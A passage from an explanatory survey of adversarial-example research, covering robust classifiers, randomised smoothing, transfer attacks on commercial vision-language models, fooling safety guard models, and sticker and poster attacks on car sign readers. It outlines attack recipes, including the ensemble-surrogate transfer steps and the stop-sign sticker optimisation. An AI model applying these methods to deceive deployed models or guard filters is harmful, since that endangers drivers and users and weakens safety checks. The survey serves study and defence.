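| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

This is an improvement on the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' network scored, but an attacker can still fool the leading CIFAR-10 model on about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The leading models all date from 2024, and stronger ones may exist that nobody has submitted.

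All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that is added to networks after adversarial training. For each channel, a group of related numbers passed between the network's layers, it records the mean and standard deviation over the training images. It then replaces any value close to its channel's mean with that mean. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little useful information but give an attacker something to exploit. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%, and on ImageNet it raised another network's from 59.56% to 62.12%.

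These last gains deserve some suspicion, because replacing a range of values with a constant makes the gradient zero across that range, and Athalye and colleagues warned about defenses that hide the gradient in this way. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and tested an attack designed to get around it. Accuracy fell only from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% of the network without MeanSparse. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, also did worse against the modified network than against the original. But they ran both checks on ResNet-18, not on the large networks that lead the table. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' unmodified network first on CIFAR-10. About 74% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet are safer figures for what adversarial training itself has achieved.

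The loss of clean accuracy is better established, though its size depends on the comparison. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from published sources, so the two groups differ in more than whether training included attacks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a closer comparison, with the same three network designs trained both ways on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points, similar to the ResNet-18 result above.

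A buyer would compare the leading robust model with the best ordinary one, even if their designs differ. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model is right 99.5% of the time, and the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Where attacks are rare, the defence could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 robustness was simply a matter of scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, since CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images. They then fitted formulas to the results. With artificial images as good as real ones, the main formula has the form

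loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow. E does not shrink, so it represents the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. The fitted value corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. By correcting this, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best result with 20% less computation, and with more computation they reached 73.71%. But the formulas predict very slow progress after that. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. The group's best model took more than 10²¹ operations, up to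 a billion times fewer.

An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, and it covers only one family of networks, one small dataset and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues say that a better method could change the curve. The forecast is good evidence against waiting for larger computers to solve the problem, but much weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved.

Another possible explanation for the 90% ceiling is that some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong before the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. Some had become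 too ambiguous to identify. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, a picture labelled "horse" might now seem to show another animal.

Assuming people would classify all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the formula's ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

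This undermines the usual assumption that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change what an image shows. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and an attack on a robust network has to alter features that people also use. The exact count of 727 is less certain, because only three colleagues judged the images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals, so some of the 727 were probably hard to read before the attack. Even on the generous count, the network misread 1,902 valid images, so bad labels explain only part of its failures.

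### Attackers who lack the parameters

AutoAttack gives the attacker the network's parameters, which people outside the company that runs it seldom have. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks, which don't need them, on two versions of ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

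The best attacks nearly always worked against the ordinary network. TREMBA and BASES, two hybrid attacks that combine a surrogate model with queries to the target, succeeded 89.56% and 81.08% of the time, but only 3.56% and 2.83% of the time against the adversarially trained network. No attack reached 17% against that network. Yet its defence was a simple one from 2020, and AutoAttack, which has full access to the network, beat it on 43.84% of images. Giving the hybrid attacks four times as many queries did not close the gap, though TREMBA passed 30% when allowed much larger perturbations.

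A defence with mediocre results in a white-box test may still stop most attackers who lack inside access to the model and keep to small perturbations. The many successful black-box attacks on undefended models are weak evidence of how the same attacks would do against a defended one.

Attackers can adapt, however, because researchers publish their robust networks. Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogates with robust ones and attacked Swin-L, the strongest single network in their study. The success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% for BASES and from 0.53% to 8.16% for another attack, GHOST. But robust surrogates made attacks on an ordinary target less successful, so an attacker would want to know, or guess, how the target was trained.

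Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover clean accuracy. In the tests, one such combination ranked second of the nine defended models under AutoAttack, but it did worse than networks with plain adversarial training against several transfer attacks. This was probably because perturbations made on ordinary surrogates also fooled its ordinary network.

### Guarantees from random noise

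Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, but a proof can give a lower limit. Croce and Hein report an MNIST model for which the two limits are close. It kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, and a proof had already shown that no attack within that budget could reduce its accuracy below 93.32%.

Exact checks of that kind are hard to carry out on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty by treating the network as a black box. To classify an image, the program makes many copies and adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network labels each copy, and the program returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer then cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

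R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The formula comes from calculating how much a perturbation of length d could change these probabilities. Moving the image by d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the copies labelled A from the rest. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The first value exceeds the second, so A stays ahead, whenever d is less than R. In the example, both probabilities reach one half at d = 0.64.

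This argument doesn't depend on the network's design or on any particular attack, so hidden gradients cannot inflate the result. But the program has to estimate pA from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. Every image needs its own sample, so a guaranteed answer takes far more computation than an ordinary one.

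The radius is also small compared with the attacks above. Moving all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. To cover a change of that size with σ = 0.5, the program would need more than 27,000 noisy copies, all with the same label. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 4/255 everywhere has a length of about 6.1, nearly ten times the radius in the example. More noise can extend the radius, but σ = 0.5 is already half the range from black to white, and heavier noise makes images harder to classify. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

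Even a large radius guarantees only that the label will not change, not that it is correct. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the underlying network without the noise gets no protection from it. It also covers only changes that are small in Euclidean length, which excludes many that people would barely notice, such as a slight rotation or a single pixel turned from black to white.

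## General-purpose models that read images

The networks in the last two sections pick from a fixed list of labels, and most of the researchers who attacked them had access to their parameters. GPT, Claude and Gemini instead take a picture along with a question and reply in free text, and the companies that run them keep the parameters secret.

In many of these models, an image encoder much like the classifiers above turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes those numbers together with the question. Open models often use an encoder from the CLIP family, which was trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its matching caption similar lists of numbers. If an attacker can make the encoder represent a butterfly as a person asleep in bed, the language model has little other information about what the picture shows.

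### Attacks without the parameters

One route is to question the model repeatedly. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can compute the loss L from them and estimate the gradient by trial. They pick a random direction u, submit x + σu and x − σu for some small number σ, and note how much the loss differs. After n random directions, the average

g = (1/n) Σ u · [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ

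approximates the gradient. The attack can then proceed like PGD, at a cost of 2n queries per step. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets a wrong answer and move it towards the original photograph, keeping each small step only if the answer stays wrong. Nie and colleagues list six methods of the first kind and three of the second.

Neither suits a chat assistant well. The assistant replies in sentences, which often stay the same when the picture changes slightly, so the attacker would learn nothing from many of the queries. Each query also costs money, and the company could notice a long run of nearly identical pictures.

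The other route is transfer, which needs no queries until the altered picture is finished. Recent attacks on commercial models mostly follow the same outline:

1. Choose a source photograph, which people will see, and a target photograph, which shows what the model should report instead.
2. Choose several open image encoders as surrogates.
3. Cut random crops from the altered source and from the target, and run them through every surrogate.
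4. Measure how similar the surrogates' outputs are for the two pictures, and average over crops and surrogates.
5. Use the gradient to change the pixels so that this average rises, keeping within the budget.
6. Repeat the last three steps a few hundred times, then submit the result to the commercial model.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises

(1/MK) Σₘ Σₖ cos(Eₘ(Aₖ(x + δ)), Eₘ(Bₖ(t)))

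where x is the source, t is the target, E₁ to E_M are the surrogate encoders, and Aₖ and Bₖ are the random crops in each of K pairs. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

A perturbation computed on one encoder tends to depend on quirks that other encoders lack. Averaging over several encoders and many versions of the picture favours changes that work across them, which are more likely to work on an unknown model too. In Nie and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, the attack's success rate rose from 60.0% with one surrogate encoder to 81.4% with three. With three surrogates, using three crops per round instead of ten lowered the rate to 71.7%.

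Nie and colleagues' attack also uses a similarity between encoders. They ran 1,000 captioned pictures through two surrogates and two open target models, and compared how each layer arranged the pictures. The later layers of the surrogates and targets arranged them in similar ways, and the closest matches were not always at the last layer, where earlier attacks had aimed. The attack therefore aims at several late layers at once. It also pushes the picture towards a caption of the target picture and away from a caption of the source picture.

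Adversarial examples still transfer best between models with similar designs. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) compute perturbations by averaging over copies of the picture, randomly tilted and stretched as if seen from other angles. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, a network of the same general type, on 99.9% of photographs, but fooled ConViT, which is built on the transformer design common in language models, on 54.3%.

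An attacker can also combine the two routes. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of the photograph and ask a model to describe what remains. They also ask leading questions about the scene they want it to report. They then perturb the photograph most where covering it changes the answers most, still computing the perturbation on surrogates. Tested on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded up to 97% of the time when they questioned the target, and up to 93% when they questioned an open model instead. These are best cases, so they are a poor measure of how much querying the target helps, but they do suggest that an attacker can do well without it.

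### Ten commercial models

Nie and colleagues' average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, mentioned in the first section, comes from a test that paired 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks with 1,000 randomly chosen targets from the COCO collection. They used three CLIP encoders as surrogates. Each altered picture took about four minutes to compute on a single consumer graphics card.

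Two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, succeeded 36.2% and 44.0% of the time with the same surrogates. The strongest earlier method, which used a fourth surrogate, reached 65.5%. The new attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap version of Gemini. Its lowest success rate among the ten models was 62.3%, on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5.

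Free text has no label to check, so the test compared descriptions. The attacked model described the altered picture and the target picture, and another language model scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. Chance matches can explain little of the result, because two weaker attacks succeeded only 0.6% and 2.1% of the time under the same rule.

But the rule does not require the model's description to match the target completely. The scoring instructions allow 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or lack details. In one printed example, the source image shows a motorboat and the target shows a group of sheep in a field. Claude reported three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Other models called some altered pictures surreal or distorted, which might warn an attentive user.

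The perturbation budget was also large, at 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet in tests of defended classifiers. Average success on six of the ten models fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, it was 40% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25% on Kimi K2.5. Commercial models are clearly still vulnerable, but the headline figure should be reported with its budget.

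The altered pictures also made the models worse at answering specific questions. Nie and colleagues took 300 photographs from VQA v2.0, a standard set of questions about pictures, and asked the same six models some of its questions about them. The models averaged 60.7% accuracy on the original photographs and 16.1% on the altered ones. The damage from the attack is the drop of about 45 points, not the whole 84% error rate, because the models missed many answers without any attack.

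Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning gave no consistent protection against adversarial images. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high effort. A rise that small could be chance if the test used only a hundred or so pictures, so it is better evidence that reasoning did not help than that it did harm. A likely explanation is that the reasoning starts from the encoder's output. If that output already represents the wrong scene, the model may just reason about the wrong scene for longer.

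### Newer models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed a similar attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The attack compares the source and target pictures both as a whole and in small regions, and it averages over changes in brightness and colour. In August 2026, they ran it on models newer than those in the main comparison, using 1,000 pairs of photographs for each model and a budget of 16/255. The table also gives results for MPCAttack, which had the best average of the earlier methods they tested.

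| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 25.0% to 31.5% | 55.7% to 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted both attacks somewhat better than their predecessors, while the newer Google model did slightly worse. The older attack was much less effective against GPT-5.6 than against GPT-5.5, but the newer attack succeeded more often on GPT-5.6 than the older one had on GPT-5.5. An unchanged attack may therefore work less well on newer models even if the underlying weakness remains. All three companies have released more models since August, and these rates may not hold for them.

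Small differences between studies mean little, and figures from the two papers are not a reliable way to rank their new attacks. Both groups ran MPCAttack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same budget, with source photographs from the same competition, but Nie and colleagues measured 76.7% and Jia and colleagues 62.1%. The random choice of targets and the way the descriptions were scored could both have contributed to the gap.

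### How the question changes the score

Liang and colleagues show that an attack's measured success depends heavily on the question the model is asked. They altered 100 photographs, again at a budget of 16/255, using only ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, as the surrogate. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack. They then asked two questions about each picture. The first named the correct label and asked whether the picture was a photo of it, so "no" was a success. The second asked what the main object was, and a language model judged whether the reply matched the label or a synonym.

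| Model | Success, yes-or-no question | Success, open question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 | 59% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 67% |
| Average | 66.0% | 75.0% |

Both columns use the same pictures, but the rates differ by 10 to 20 points, and not always in the same direction. Claude 3.5 looks much more robust than Qwen2-VL on the yes-or-no question but equally weak on the open one. The yes-or-no question contains the right answer, which may help a model that is inclined to agree with the user. The open question can count a reasonable reply as an error because many ImageNet labels are narrow, as when a model answers "dog" and the label is a particular breed.

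These models are now old, and 100 photographs is a small sample. But researchers running newer tests also have to decide what counts as a mistake, because the models write sentences instead of choosing a label. That choice can change the result as much as a better attack does.

### Safe pictures flagged as unsafe

Many services use a separate guard model to label each request, including any pictures, as safe or unsafe before the main model sees it. Attacks can make the guard model label unsafe requests as safe or safe ones as unsafe, but a false alarm on a harmless picture is the clearer example of misrecognition. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker posting altered landscapes and pet photographs online. People with no connection to the attacker download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, which the guard model then blocks.

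The attacker doesn't know what those people will ask, so a perturbation that works with only one question is of little use. Shi and colleagues therefore push the encoder's representation of the harmless picture towards those of a varied collection of unsafe pictures. They also train the perturbation to produce the answer "unsafe" for a few sample questions. Using a variety of unsafe pictures raised the attack's success rate from 38% with one picture to 82% with 50.

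They tested four open guard models with full access to the parameters, on everyday photographs paired with realistic requests not used in the attack. Without an attack, the models flagged at most 0.4% of cases. In one of the two photograph collections, they flagged 75.6% to 85.9% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255, and 70.4% to 80.6% at 8/255. The attacker could also choose which category of harm a model reported. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, labelled harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time when the reference pictures all came from that category.

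Pictures perturbed to fool one guard model fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences between the models' image encoders. They also optimised each picture on a single model, whereas the attacks on GPT and Claude rely on averaging over several encoders. Their results show a serious weakness in guard models whose parameters anyone can download, but not that the same pictures would fool a commercial service that uses a secret guard model.

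### Defences that helped

The simplest defence is to clean up the picture before the model processes it. Jia and colleagues tried six ways of doing this on six commercial models, with 100 pairs of photographs for each. The attacks' average success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression, to 60.5% with a filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood, and to 58.7% with DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations. In Shi and colleagues' tests of false alarms at 8/255, smoothing cut success from 78.4% to 61.4%. More than half the attacks still worked, although the attackers had not prepared for the cleaning. An attacker who expected it could include the same filter among the random changes that the attack averages over.

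Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, report a larger benefit from making stronger random changes to the picture when the model is used. They tested LLaVA, an open model that combines a CLIP encoder with a language model. The random changes raised its performance under attack from nearly zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered pictures. However, the test assumes an attacker who knows the model's parameters but not about the random changes. Athalye and colleagues defeated several random defences for classifiers by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and the same approach might work here.

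Adversarial training protects a model without relying on a secret. Earlier defenders trained CLIP encoders on attacked images but kept their outputs close to those of the original encoders, so that the new encoders could be swapped into an existing model. Malik and colleagues dropped that restriction. They took encoders adversarially trained on very large collections of pictures and captions, and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. Under strong attacks, accuracy on questions about pictures was on average 11.7% higher than with the swapped-in encoders.

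When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA model with an ordinary image encoder, the model got worse on both attacked and unaltered pictures. The same training added another 4.3% to accuracy under attack when they started from an encoder that was already robust. This suggests that the weakness lies mainly in the encoder, and that a language model cannot easily learn to make up for it.

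## Road signs and commercial cars

The attacks in the previous sections altered an image file just before a model processed it. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign usually can't access that file, but they can alter the sign itself. The car's camera takes many pictures of the sign from slightly different positions, so the alteration has to work in most of them.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the main obstacles:

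- The distance and angle change as the car approaches, and the light and weather vary.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not the background behind it.
- A camera may not pick up a very faint change.
- Printers cannot reproduce every colour exactly.

The faint pattern that turned a panda into a gibbon would probably not survive the last two.

### Optimising over many conditions

The standard remedy is to simulate these conditions while computing the perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this "expectation over transformation". Their attack looks for an altered object x′ that maximises

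E[log P(t | T(x′))] − λ · E[d(T(x′), T(x))]

Here T is a random set of viewing conditions, and T(x′) is the picture that the camera would take of the object under them. P is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen wrong label t, d measures how different the altered and original objects look, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. E is the average over the conditions. The attack repeats four steps:

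1. Draw a batch of random distances, angles, lighting conditions and so on.
2. Compute how the altered object would look under each.
3. Compute the gradient for each picture and average the results.
4. Adjust the object's colours in the direction of the average.

A change that works only when certain pixels line up exactly will help in one picture but not in the next, so it adds little to the average. The attack therefore tends to find changes that work from many viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues found that changes generally had to be larger to work under a wider range of conditions.

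*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* describes a 3D-printed turtle coloured so that Inception v3 would label it "rifle", a target picked at random. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times and classified it correctly twice. A baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. This was a white-box attack on a single network, but it showed that changes of viewpoint do not always undo an adversarial example.

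### Stickers on a stop sign

Physical attacks often use an adversarial patch, a perturbation that covers only part of an object or scene but can change that part by any amount. The budgets of 8/255 or 16/255 no longer apply, and people can see the patch. The attacker only needs them to ignore it and still read the sign correctly.

Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers to look like graffiti. Their attack minimises

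λ‖M·δ‖ + N + E[L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)]

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. N is a penalty for colours that a printer reproduces badly. The last term is the average loss for the wrong label t over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match each picture. Some pictures were real photographs taken at various distances and angles, because simulation alone might miss physical effects. To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. This showed where changes had the most effect.

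The target label was "Speed Limit 45". The researchers photographed a real stop sign with the stickers from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and their classifier gave the target label every time, though sometimes by a small margin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car that approached from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave the target label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second classifier labeled a stop sign with similar stickers "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the sampled frames.

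These figures are for small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves and attacked with full access to the parameters. They cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With rougher, partly random crops, the first classifier gave a wrong label about 90% of the time and the target label about 70% of the time.

Cropping matters because a car has to find a sign before it can read it. To do this it uses a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in a scene and labels each one. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that careful cropping had removed most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector places its boxes less exactly,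 so the pattern keeps shifting within the box, and the detector may also use the surroundings.

The critics were right about these stickers, but the "currently" in their title was a necessary qualification. Eykholt's group soon developed a version of its attack that worked on YOLO, and three of the four critics also produced signs that fooled detectors before the end of 2017.

### One real car in 2019

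In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a car electronics company, attacked the sign reader of a production car. They had no access to the reader's parameters, so they computed the perturbations on their own classifiers, using new random conditions at every step. They restricted the changes to shades of grey, which can pass for dirt or sun damage on a speed limit sign.

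The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to fool the car, so they screened the signs first. They showed about 1,500 on a television, photographed them from many angles and ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled that classifier from more than 90% of the viewpoints where it read the original sign correctly. The researchers chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove the car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel.

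About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, on almost every lap. The researchers had already discarded most of the candidates, so this rate doesn't apply to all such signs, but a real attacker could do the same screening without the target car. The definition of success was also slightly generous because it included signs that froze the car's sign reader for about a minute, though signs that the car ignored counted as failures.

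### Four commercial models

The result could have been specific to that car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 or 2024 car models from brands popular in the US. They don't say which results belong to which car, but the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

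Researchers tested hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a real sign. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits and one could read both, giving five functions to attack. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks and computed each on two surrogate detectors. Across the five functions, this made 30 combinations. They tried each combination three times on a rooftop car park, in sunshine at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the signs every time.

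| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018), from Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

FTE, the attack with the best published record, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle. For the other two attacks, every combination worked either all three times or not at all.

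The two successful attacks, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, both fooled the stop sign function of the same car. Their stickers made the car miss the stop sign every time but had no effect on its reading of speed limits. None of the stickers fooled the other three cars under the test conditions. The average of 6.67% therefore doesn't describe the risk to any one driver well.

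The test is much better evidence than earlier trials on single cars, but it can't rule out occasional success for any one combination. An attack that worked on 63% of runs would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The attacks also had to be rebuilt because their inventors had not released the code, so they may differ from the originals. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

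### Hiding a sign and faking one

Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason for the failures is that the cars store signs in memory. To test this, they showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds. These cars seemed to keep each sign in memory until they had passed its location.

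An attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because the car remembers a sign after a single detection. For the same reason, a single success is enough to make the car register a sign that isn't there.

Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, probability of hiding it throughout. An attack that fakes a sign only 10% of the time at each chance has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, probability of succeeding at least once. The first attack is nine times as likely as the second to succeed on a single picture, but only about one seventh as likely to succeed over the whole approach.

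Pictures taken a fraction of a second apart look much alike, so the chances are not really independent. If every picture gave the same result, the rates would stay at 90% and 10%. Real cars probably fall between that case and full independence.

Wang and colleagues' own measure divides the approach into n stretches of road and uses the attack's average success per frame, fᵢ, in each:

- success at hiding = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)
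- success at faking = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

The car has m = d/(vτ) chances to memorise a sign, where d is the distance at which it can first detect the sign, v is its speed and τ is how long it must see a sign to memorise it. The formulas still multiply probabilities as if the chances were independent, but they allow for an attack that works better at some distances than at others.

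The researchers measured the three hiding attacks on ordinary detectors, then used this formula to estimate how often each would hide a stop sign from a car with a memory:

| Attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
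| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail because it works poorly at one range of distances. With full access to the detector, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Faking a sign is easier than hiding one. In the transfer tests, SIB's method for faking a stop sign had an estimated success rate of 64.2%, about five times that of its method for hiding one.

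The estimates depend heavily on τ, the time a car needs to remember a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car test showed only that one second is enough. For SIB's white-box results over the last 30 metres at 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 70% if τ is one second, 50% if it is half a second and 3% if it is a tenth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of τ from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds, so their figures are rough guides.

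A car's speed also affects how long it has to detect a sign. Starting 50 metres away, it has about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If memory is as important as the researchers think, hiding a sign was harder in the slow rooftop test than it would be on a road, and the 6.67% figure may be too low for normal driving.

However, memory cannot explain all the results. The car without a long memory no longer had the sign stored after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested, yet all six attacks on it failed. The car that missed stop signs had a long memory. The cars' detectors may differ from the surrogates in ways that stop many attacks from transferring, but Wang and colleagues could not check this because the manufacturers keep the designs secret.

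An attack that makes a classifier label one sign as another, as Eykholt and colleagues' stickers did, is harder to predict. The attack must work from far away if the car keeps the first label it assigns, but it may have to work close up if later detections replace earlier ones.

### Fake signs on commercial cars

A more recent test fits the prediction about faking. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that a detector would mistake for a sign but a person would see as graffiti or an advertisement. One shows a ghost where a stop sign would have its lettering. They drove two commercial cars past such posters, placed either ahead of the car or off to one side, ten times for each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing"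 sign on 97% of the runs.

The posters work because people and detectors recognise stop signs differently. When the researchers removed the word "STOP" from their designs, people answered "stop sign" in only 19% of viewings, but the detector still detected one in 82% of test images. The detector seemed to rely more on shape and colour.

These posters stretch the definition of an adversarial example because they are new pictures, not slightly altered ones. They also don't deceive everyone as intended. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the posters contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, and only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. The test covered only two cars and two kinds of sign, so the 97% figure, like the 6.67% figure, is not a general rate.

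A car may also display a wrong sign on its dashboard without acting on it. The researchers tested the vehicle's actions only in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made it stop in all ten trials. Three older kinds of fake never made it stop, mainly because the detector recognised them too late to affect the vehicle's decisions. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised the new fake from 30 metres away, but one of the older ones only from about 15.

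Defences have drawbacks here too. NutNet, a filter that removes suspicious patches, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector found only 4% of genuine signs. With another filter, NAPGuard, the detector found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

### Patterns that mislead depth estimation

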